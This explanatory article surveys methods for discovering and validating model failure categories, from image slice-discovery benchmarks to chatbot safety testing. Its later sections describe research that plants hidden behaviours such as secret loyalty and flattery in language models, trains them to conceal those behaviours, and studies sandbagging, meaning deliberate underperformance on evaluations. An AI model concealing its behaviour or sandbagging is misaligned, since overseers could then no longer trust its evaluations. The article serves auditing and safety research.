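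This is a problem for earlier evaluations that judged a method by whether people could describe its groups. By that measure, Domino and PlaneSpot are practically equal, but far more of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct. Johnson and colleagues think incorrect descriptions arise because the methods look for groups with many errors, so they may return an unrepresentative sample of a larger group on which the model does fine.

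The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Agreement was this low even though the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did.

A team that asks one person or one language model to describe a group of failures therefore gets only one of several possible descriptions. Collecting a few descriptions from different people and testing them all would be better.

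### How far the study's results extend

The students knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the images. A radiologist looking at X-rays, or a content moderator reading comments, might notice patterns that a student would miss. The study also covered only one small model and everyday photographs, so its percentages may not apply to larger models or to text.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers found matching images, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. The researchers therefore used CLIP to choose the comparison images as well, so that both sets would have a similar bias.

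Comparing the matching images with all images of the object instead lowered the share of correct descriptions to 53% for Domino, 41% for PlaneSpot and 20% for random errors. Searching for images that were closer to the description than to the object's name found harder images and raised the shares to 89%, 67% and 48%.

The order of the three stayed the same each time, and Domino always did significantly better than random errors. The number of images that fit never predicted correctness. These findings are much more reliable than the exact figure of 73%.

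### A coherent category with no performance gap

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 10,000 harmful requests and it fails on 10% of them. In 200 of the requests, the user asks how people did something harmful in the past. The chatbot fails on 20 of these, which is also 10%.

A method that separates failures from passes could return those 20 prompts as a group. All of them are failures that fit the description "asks for harmful information as a question about history". But the chatbot succeeds on 90% of historical prompts and 90% of all prompts, so the performance gap is zero. If the developer responds by training the chatbot to refuse historical questions, it may start refusing history students and end up no safer than other training would have made it.

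If the team kept its passes, it can find the other 180 historical prompts and see that the framing makes no difference. If it kept only the failures, it needs new prompts. Out of 100 fresh historical prompts, about 10 would fail, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 points. Anything from about 4 to 16 failures would be unsurprising. A true failure rate of 40% would be obvious from 100 prompts, but a rate of 15% could easily go unnoticed. With 500 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and a rate of 15% would usually stand out.

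### Finding prompts that fit

The team should write down the description, along with rules for difficult cases, before it looks at any test prompts. For the historical category, it has to decide whether the 1990s count as history and whether a request for a scene in a historical novel fits. If it changes the description after seeing the results, it needs to test the new version on prompts it hasn't used yet.

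People often redefine a category after seeing the examples it matches. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a language model searched a dataset for texts related to gender on behalf of a researcher. Many of the texts it found only contained words such as "he" or "she". The researcher then realised that the goal had been to find examples of power imbalance, and most of the texts from a second search fit that description.

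The easiest source of test prompts is data the team already has. The team can split this data at the start, write descriptions from one half and test them on the other. A language model can read each prompt in the second half and decide whether it fits a description. Keyword search is usually too crude for this. In a set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location contained the word "location". Adding words such as "walk" and "near" raised this to 65%.

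SemSlicer uses a language model to select the texts that belong to a described category. The researchers tested it on 26 categories for which they already had labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belonged to the category with the share of the category's texts that were selected. The best version, which needed some human help, averaged 75.9%, and the best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%.

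That was accurate enough to find weaknesses. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 categories, and the automatic version identified all seven, with one false alarm. Mistakes about which texts fit mostly make a gap look smaller. If a chatbot fails on 40% of role-play prompts and 4% of the others, and only 70% of the selected prompts really use role-play, the measured failure rate is

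0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 4% = 29.2%

This is still far above 4%. The calculation assumes that the chatbot fails on the wrongly selected prompts as often as on other prompts without role-play. It shows why a small gap needs more accurate selection.

### Near misses and blind labelling

When the existing data contains too few prompts that fit the description, the team has to write more. It should also write near misses, which are similar prompts that lack the described trait.

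Suppose the chatbot fails on 30 out of 100 new historical prompts. The team can rewrite each prompt to ask for the same information without mentioning the past. If the chatbot also fails on 28 of the rewritten prompts, the requests themselves are hard for it and the historical framing has little effect. If it fails on only 10, the framing contributes to the failures.

Another near miss would keep the academic tone but drop the history, for instance by presenting the request as chemistry coursework. If the chatbot also fails on about 30% of those requests, "historical framing" is too narrow a name for the problem. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest showing people examples that contradict their description, because people tend to look for examples that support it.

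The labeller who decides whether a prompt fits the category should see only the prompt, not the response or the verdict. A labeller who knows that a prompt passed may be tempted to dismiss it as "not really historical". Suppose that 10 out of 100 fresh prompts fail, the same rate as outside the category, and the labeller dismisses 50 of the 90 passes. The category's failure rate then becomes 10 out of 50, or 20%, which creates a false gap of 10 points.

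These precautions don't detect a category that a biased judge created, because the same judge will probably misread the new responses too. So people also need to read some of the responses.

### Testing many categories at once

The risk of wrongly flagging at least one category as a weakness grows quickly with the number of categories tested. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸, if the tests are independent).

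A standard correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team tests m categories and sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and accepts its category and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted categories to at most 5%.

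Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the team accepts the first two categories. The third would have counted as significant if the team had tested it alone. Chung and colleagues use a related method called α-investing, which suits their system because the system tests slices one after another.

A significant gap can still be too small to matter. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size, which compares the gap with the spread of individual results:

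effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

If each response is graded pass or fail, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 11% of 10,000 prompts in a category and 10% of 10,000 other prompts. The difference is statistically significant, but the effect size is 0.03, well below the 0.2 that usually counts as small. If the chatbot fails on 40% of role-play prompts and 4% of other prompts, the effect size is 0.97, which counts as large.

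### A similar check on language models

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these steps to a related problem, finding how a model's behaviour changes when developers modify it. Its descriptions therefore cover differences between two versions of a model rather than prompts on which one model fails.

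For each group of related prompts, a language model compared about 20 pairs of responses from the two versions and described how they differed. Another language model then used that description to score responses to different prompts, without being told which version had written them. A description passed if the scores separated the two versions better than chance after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

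Pope and colleagues compared three modified models with their originals. Other developers had trained one on another model's written reasoning and made another forget Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues made the third by editing ten facts in a model. On a set of prompts about personality and values, the language model wrote 135 descriptions for each modification. On average, 108 passed the test for the training on reasoning, 41 for the edited facts and none for the forgetting. The language model wrote plausible descriptions even when the test could confirm no difference, so without the test a reader could not have told which ones to believe.

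Some of the confirmed differences were surprising. For example, one of the ten edited facts concerned the capital of Albania, and the edited model often described entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union.

The choice of prompts limited what the test could find. For the model that had forgotten Harry Potter, no descriptions passed with the first set of prompts, but about 10 of the 50 from a second set did. In the second set, the model had to complete statements about people and other subjects, and it often left blanks or got facts wrong. A category of safety failures can likewise fail the check because the test prompts don't bring out the problem. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures and those that appear only under attack, which are often the ones safety testers care about most.

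Passing the test doesn't show that a description is the best one either. When the researchers told a model to adopt a particular persona, nearly every description passed, but only about 65% named the persona. The others mostly described related traits less precisely. In a safety test, "academic framing" might also pass when the real weakness is historical framing, and only prompts that fit one description but not the other would show the difference.

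### Why this is harder with text

Gao and colleagues could find real photographs of almost any everyday scene on the web. Nobody has a comparable public collection of harmful requests to chatbots, so safety testers often have a language model write them. These prompts may be tidier and more explicit about what the user wants than real ones, so the chatbot may refuse them more often. Which model writes the test inputs also matters, as the MultiMon study showed when a weaker model wrote the new pairs.

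Yang and colleagues saw a possible sign of the problem when adding examples written by a language model to SemSlicer's instructions lowered its average F1 score from 71.6% to 68.9%. They suspect that the examples were too unrealistic. The score measures how well SemSlicer decides which texts fit a category, so the drop doesn't show how much a chatbot's failure rate would change.

When a team has to use generated prompts, the same writer should produce the comparison prompts, so that any general oddity in the writing affects both sets. Johnson and colleagues did something similar when they used CLIP to choose both sets of images. Testing even 50 real prompts as well would give a rough idea of whether the generated ones give similar results.

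People also disagree about which examples belong in a category. *HiBug2* (2025) gives this as one reason slice discovery is hard to evaluate even for images, and text seems at least as difficult. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had put in a category but human annotators had not. They argue that 24 did belong, such as comments that mentioned scripture or church in a category about Christians. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which sorts cases where language models got a required output format wrong, an annotator working blind agreed with the category labels only 69.0% of the time. The check covered three categories and had only one annotator, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

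To deal with this, a team can have two people decide which prompts fit the description, and report the disputed ones separately. Suppose they agree that 60 prompts are historical, and the chatbot fails on 18 of them (30%). They disagree about another 40, and it fails on 4 (10%). Combining all 100 gives a failure rate of 22%, which makes the weakness look milder and broader than it is. If the chatbot fails on 10% of prompts overall, the disputed prompts are no worse than average, so the team should narrow the description to exclude them and test it again on new prompts.

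## Measuring what a discovery method finds and misses

Testing each reported category on new examples catches false reports but can't reveal weaknesses the discovery method missed. If a chatbot has ten weaknesses and the method correctly reports only one, that report passes the test and the other nine stay hidden. Researchers count the misses by using models with planted slices.

Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work on image models in which fixing one weakness often made others worse. A developer whose list of weaknesses is incomplete may worsen the missing ones without noticing.

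### Domino's 1,235 tests

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on many "settings", each consisting of a labelled dataset, a classifier that does badly on a known slice, and a record of which examples belong to that slice. The slices came from existing labels. ImageNet, for instance, sorts 1.2 million photographs into a hierarchy of 1,000 classes, so a narrow class can serve as a slice of a broader one. CelebA has over 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. The medical settings used 12-second EEG recordings and chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions.

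The researchers altered each dataset in a way that matched one of the three causes of failure:

- For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. In 1,000 portraits, half with neckties and half with glasses, a correlation of 0.6 would mean 400 people with both, 400 with neither, 100 with only a necktie and 100 with only glasses.
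- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the examples in a subclass.

Altering the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on it will be weak on the slice, so the researchers trained one on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the slice. This left 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used X-rays and 30 used EEG recordings.

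A separate set of 1,603 settings used simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice are random. A trained classifier may have other weaknesses that nobody has labelled. A method gets no credit for finding those, so results on trained classifiers may understate how much it finds.

Each method formed groups from one part of the data and then assigned examples from another part to those groups. A planted slice counted as found if its examples made up a large enough share of at least one group. Domino found 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, and earlier methods found at most 23%.

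The 36% depends on the mix of slices. Correlation slices made up 706 of the settings (57%), and rare slices made up 202 (16%). Domino generally did worse on rare slices, whichever embedding it used, so it would probably find fewer weaknesses in a model that mostly fails on unusual examples.

The test also doesn't penalize false reports, because it scores each planted slice only by its best-matching group. A method that returned one good group and 24 meaningless ones would get full marks.

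### SpotCheck

To count false reports, researchers have to know every weakness a classifier has. Nobody can list and check all the possible subgroups in a collection of real photographs, so Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a framework that generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. It then trains a classifier to detect squares. An object can be blue or orange, solid or striped, and normal-sized or small. The background can be white or grey, and plain or speckled.

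Six to eight of these features vary within a dataset. A planted slice is a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers planted one to three slices in each classifier by mislabeling every training picture in those slices. The trained classifiers were right on about 99% of pictures outside the planted slices and almost none inside, so any other weakness could cause only a few errors.

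SpotCheck's measures start with the precision of a group G with respect to a true slice T:

precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|

This is the share of the group's images that belong to the slice. If it reaches a threshold, the group "belongs to" the slice. SpotCheck then combines all the groups that belong to T and computes their coverage:

coverage = |T ∩ (all groups that belong to T)| / |T|

If coverage also reaches a threshold, the method has found the slice. The discovery rate is the share of a classifier's true slices that the method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of the method's groups that belong to no true slice.

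Coverage matters because a precise group can be too narrow. Plumb and colleagues noticed an example in Domino's published results, where the planted slice was people wearing glasses but the group showed only men wearing glasses. Every image belonged to the slice, yet a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased by gender. Combining groups avoids penalising a method that splits a slice sensibly. If one group shows zebras with people and another shows zebras without people, a reader can combine them and conclude that the classifier fails on zebras.

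Suppose a classifier has one planted slice of 100 images. A method returns three non-overlapping groups, ranked A, B, C, and both thresholds are 80%.

| Group | Images | Images inside the slice | Precision | Belongs to the slice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 90% | Yes |
| B | 60 | 15 | 25% | No |
| C | 40 | 36 | 90% | Yes |

A and C together cover 81 of the 100 images, so the method has found the slice and its discovery rate is 100%. The 15 images in B don't count towards coverage, because someone looking at B would mostly see unrelated pictures. One group in three belongs to no slice, so the false discovery rate is one third.

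The order of the groups also affects the false discovery rate. SpotCheck counts false groups only down to the point in the list where the method reaches its discovery rate. Here that takes all three groups, since A alone covers only 45%. If the method had ranked B last, A and C would have been enough and the false discovery rate would have been zero. This cut-off doesn't exist when a method finds no slices, so Plumb and colleagues left those classifiers out, and their false discovery rates describe only the cases in which a method found at least one slice.

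### From drawings to photographs

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 SpotCheck classifiers and allowed each method ten groups per classifier. They then repeated the test on photographs of everyday scenes, with classifiers that detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Broad slices were defined by one kind of object, such as zebras, and specific slices also by the presence or absence of a second object, as in "elephants with people".

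Planting slices was less reliable with photographs, where 65 of 90 classifiers learned every slice the researchers tried to plant. The researchers also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, because finding slices in photographs is harder.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
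| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer slices in photographs than in drawings, even with the looser thresholds. Plumb and colleagues therefore warn against using the results on drawings to estimate how well a method will do on realistic images. The table has no false discovery rate for photographs because a group that matches no planted slice might still show a natural weakness in the model.

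The ranking also changed. Spotlight beat Domino on drawings but found less than half as many slices as Domino in photographs, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which probably suits photographs better. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs is less certain than it looks, since each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

All four methods did worse on drawings when a classifier had more planted slices, and all except Spotlight did worse when the slices were more specific. These two effects were hard to separate in photographs, because a classifier became less likely to learn specific slices when the researchers tried to plant more slices in it. They therefore ran one test that varied the number of slices but kept them all broad, and another in which every classifier had a single slice. Performance still generally fell with more slices and with more specific ones.

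In those tests, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a classifier had a single broad slice, but worse when there were several. Plumb and colleagues think Domino's own evaluation may have overstated its performance because it planted only one slice per classifier. Single-slice tests could also overstate how well a method works on chatbots, which almost certainly have more than one weakness.

All four methods also had more trouble with slices defined partly by whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The representations they use may capture which objects are in a picture better than where they are. A text embedding could similarly capture a prompt's content better than its position in a conversation.

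### When methods merge slices

Merging two slices into one group was a common reason for missing them. Suppose a classifier has two planted slices of 100 images each, and a method returns a single group with 90 images from each slice and 20 others. 90% of the group comes from real weaknesses, but its precision for either slice is 90/200, or 45%. With a precision threshold of 80%, the group matches neither slice, so the discovery rate is zero.

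A group that merges different kinds of failure is hard to use. If a group of failing prompts combined role-play in English with direct questions in Swahili, someone who was asked what the prompts had in common might answer only "harmful requests".

Plumb and colleagues traced the images in the slices that each method missed. Merged groups contained 33% of them for Spotlight, 36% for Domino and 39% for Barlow, and the share was highest for PlaneSpot. For Spotlight, 46% of these images were in groups that did belong to the right slice, so it had often found part of a slice but not enough of it. Barlow's most common problem was groups that contained too many images from outside any planted slice.

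PlaneSpot's misses were more complete. When it missed a slice, almost none of the slice's images were in a group that belonged to that slice, so a user would have no partial result to follow up.

### How broadly to draw a slice

GH-ESD (Zhang et al., December 2025) and CB-SLICE (May 2026) rely less on coverage. GH-ESD points out that people can describe the same errors broadly or narrowly, so reported slices and true slices may split or merge instead of matching one to one. Any measure of recall then depends on the rule for matching them.

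In the invented test of harmful requests, the chatbot failed on 40% of role-play prompts, with 250 such prompts on each of five topics. The table applies SpotCheck's rules, with thresholds of 80%, to different lists of true weaknesses.

| True weaknesses on the list | What the method reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play | Finds the weakness, with 100% coverage |
| Role-play | Role-play about weapons | Misses it, with 20% coverage |
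| Role-play about each topic, listed as five weaknesses | Role-play | Misses all five, with 20% precision for each |
| Role-play about each topic, listed as five weaknesses | Role-play about weapons | Finds one of the five |

In the third row, the method gives the best description of the chatbot's behaviour and scores zero. SpotCheck avoids such cases by requiring any two planted slices to differ in at least two features. Role-play about weapons and role-play about drugs differ only in topic, so they couldn't both be on the list. But a person listing a real model's weaknesses may well break this rule.

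GH-ESD covered 90% of known weaknesses under a looser matching standard, which only required a language model to judge that two descriptions were related. A related description may be broader or narrower than the weakness it matches.

### What ten examples leave out

Both papers use precision-at-10 as a main measure. It suits a person who looks at only a few examples from each group, but it can hide differences further down the list. When GH-ESD and HiBug2 used the same language model, their precision on the top five examples was almost equal (0.78 and 0.77). On the top twenty, GH-ESD scored 0.66 and HiBug2 scored 0.52.

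*CB-SLICE* adds a measure of the whole group. It matches each true slice to the group with the best top ten, then calculates the share of that entire group that belongs to the slice. These are the results for the models that learned concepts first and classes afterwards:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
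| Portraits | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Digit pairs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

On birds, the two methods score similarly on their top ten images but very differently on their whole groups. When Domino analysed an ordinary bird classifier, it scored 0.53 on the top ten and 0.05 on the whole group. In a group of 400 images, those scores would mean about five images from the true slice in the top ten and only about 15 among the other 390. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that does not use the classifier's errors, also scored 0.05 on the whole group.

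CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it groups only the misclassified images. If a slice contains 5% of all images but half of the errors, even a random selection of errors will be 50% pure, while a random selection of all images will be 5% pure. The paper suggests that leaving out correctly classified images helps explain CB-SLICE's lead.

Neither measure shows how much of a slice the method found. Suppose a slice has 100 images. One method splits them into ten groups of ten, and another returns only one of those groups. Both score 1.0 on the top ten and on the whole group, but the first method covers 100% of the slice and the second covers 10%.

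*CB-SLICE* argues for small, pure groups because a broad slice can contain several problems. A classifier may fail on young blond men and on blond men with rosy cheeks for different reasons, and a measure that rewards putting all blond men together would hide this. This is a good reason not to penalise a method for splitting a slice, but it doesn't justify ignoring the images the method never found. SpotCheck's coverage measure allows for splitting and still counts those images.

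### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. They train a known behaviour into a model, then score an auditor (a person or another language model) on whether it finds the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

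The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional model with that behaviour. The models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them to conceal it. The milder version trained them to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised admitting to it. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment gave 56 models, all of which showed the intended behaviour more than the original Llama did.

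The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
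| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

In the three best set-ups, a separate language model wrote varied prompts and the system ran them all. When the agent wrote its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%). Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs.

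More information didn't always help. Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. Similarly, a coherent group of images often led the students to the wrong description. Testing only the grouping will therefore miss some of the ways the whole process can fail.

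Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41, so the success rate on deference more than doubled even though the overall average fell. This is more evidence that testers should run several methods, including those with lower average scores.

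### Counting false accusations

*AuditBench* scores whether an auditor finds a behaviour, but doesn't penalise false reports. An auditor succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. In SpotCheck's terms, a successful auditor could have a false discovery rate as high as 90%. Every target model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rate can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

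An agent that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would sometimes be right with little investigation. A useful control would be to ask the agent for ten guesses before it has spoken to the model. MultiMon included a similar control, which asked GPT-4 for likely failures without showing it any data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has a stricter rule. A team of people investigates several models, some of which another team has trained to sandbag, meaning to do badly on an evaluation on purpose. To win outright, the investigators must assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that does it and no more than 50% to every model that doesn't. They must also support each accusation with evidence that scores at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. Investigators who accuse every model or none of them lose. A test of failure categories could use a similar rule by including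 some models with no planted weakness.

Unlike the image tests, *AuditBench* requires the agent to find suitable prompts itself or ask a tool for them. Domino and SpotCheck give each method a dataset that already contains examples of the planted slice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery may miss a kind of failure that is rare in the evaluation data. A safety tester whose prompts include no Swahili won't find a weakness in Swahili, however good the grouping is.

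But a guess about a single behaviour is easier to score than a full list of failure categories. To score a full list, testers could follow SpotCheck more closely by building prompts from recorded features, such as topic, framing, language and length, and training a model to fail on a few chosen combinations. After checking on new prompts that the model fails as intended, they could compute precision, coverage and both rates the same way as for images. Planting over-refusals would be safer than planting harmful compliance, because a model that refuses too much is annoying rather than dangerous.

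### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

All these tests rely on the assumption that a method which finds planted weaknesses will also find natural ones. Plumb and colleagues do not settle whether this is true, but their attempts to plant weaknesses give some reason to doubt it. They tried gentler ways of planting them in 50 classifiers for drawings. Mislabeling half of a slice's training images planted every intended slice in 36 classifiers, while mislabeling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the slice out of training worked in none, perhaps because the drawings were so simple that the classifiers could handle combinations they had never seen.

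Mislabelling the entire slice was the only way of planting a weakness that worked every time, but natural weaknesses rarely arise that way. Mislabelling a whole slice also produces extreme failures. SpotCheck's classifiers were wrong on almost every image in a planted slice, whereas the X-ray classifier still had an AUC of 0.77 on collapsed lungs without a drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues found weaker slices especially hard to discover, so tests with extreme slices probably overstate how many mild weaknesses a method would find.

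Photographs add a different problem, because the planted weakness may differ slightly from the intended one. Suppose researchers try to make a classifier fail on elephants with people, but it fails only on elephants with riders. Its accuracy on elephants with people still falls, so the planting appears to have worked. A method that correctly identifies elephants with riders as the weakness may then score lower because it covers only part of the intended slice.

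*AuditBench* gives more direct evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects the results. On models trained on documents, the agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger training. On models trained on demonstrations, the tool brought only a modest gain, which largely disappeared with the stronger training. Under the milder training, tools that examine or alter a model's activations raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations.

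The 14 behaviours were the same in each case, so an auditor may partly be detecting traces of the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that used simple tools for examining a model's activations to recover the content of its training documents. A chatbot that is vulnerable to role-play was probably never trained on a document describing that weakness, and may be unable to describe it. Tools that get a model to talk about itself might therefore do well in this test but be much less useful for finding natural failures.

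Planted failures are still useful for comparing methods and learning what makes a weakness hard to find. The number of slices and their specificity had similar effects in drawings and photographs, although discovery rates were much lower in photographs and the ranking of Domino and Spotlight reversed. A tester choosing a method for a chatbot should therefore plant weaknesses in more than one way and at several strengths, and rely only on differences between methods that appear each time.

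A tester can also run a discovery method on an old version of a chatbot and count how many of the weaknesses users have since documented the method finds. These failures are real, so the tester doesn't have to plant any. The result will probably be too optimistic, because the weaknesses that users have documented are likely to be the easier ones to find.
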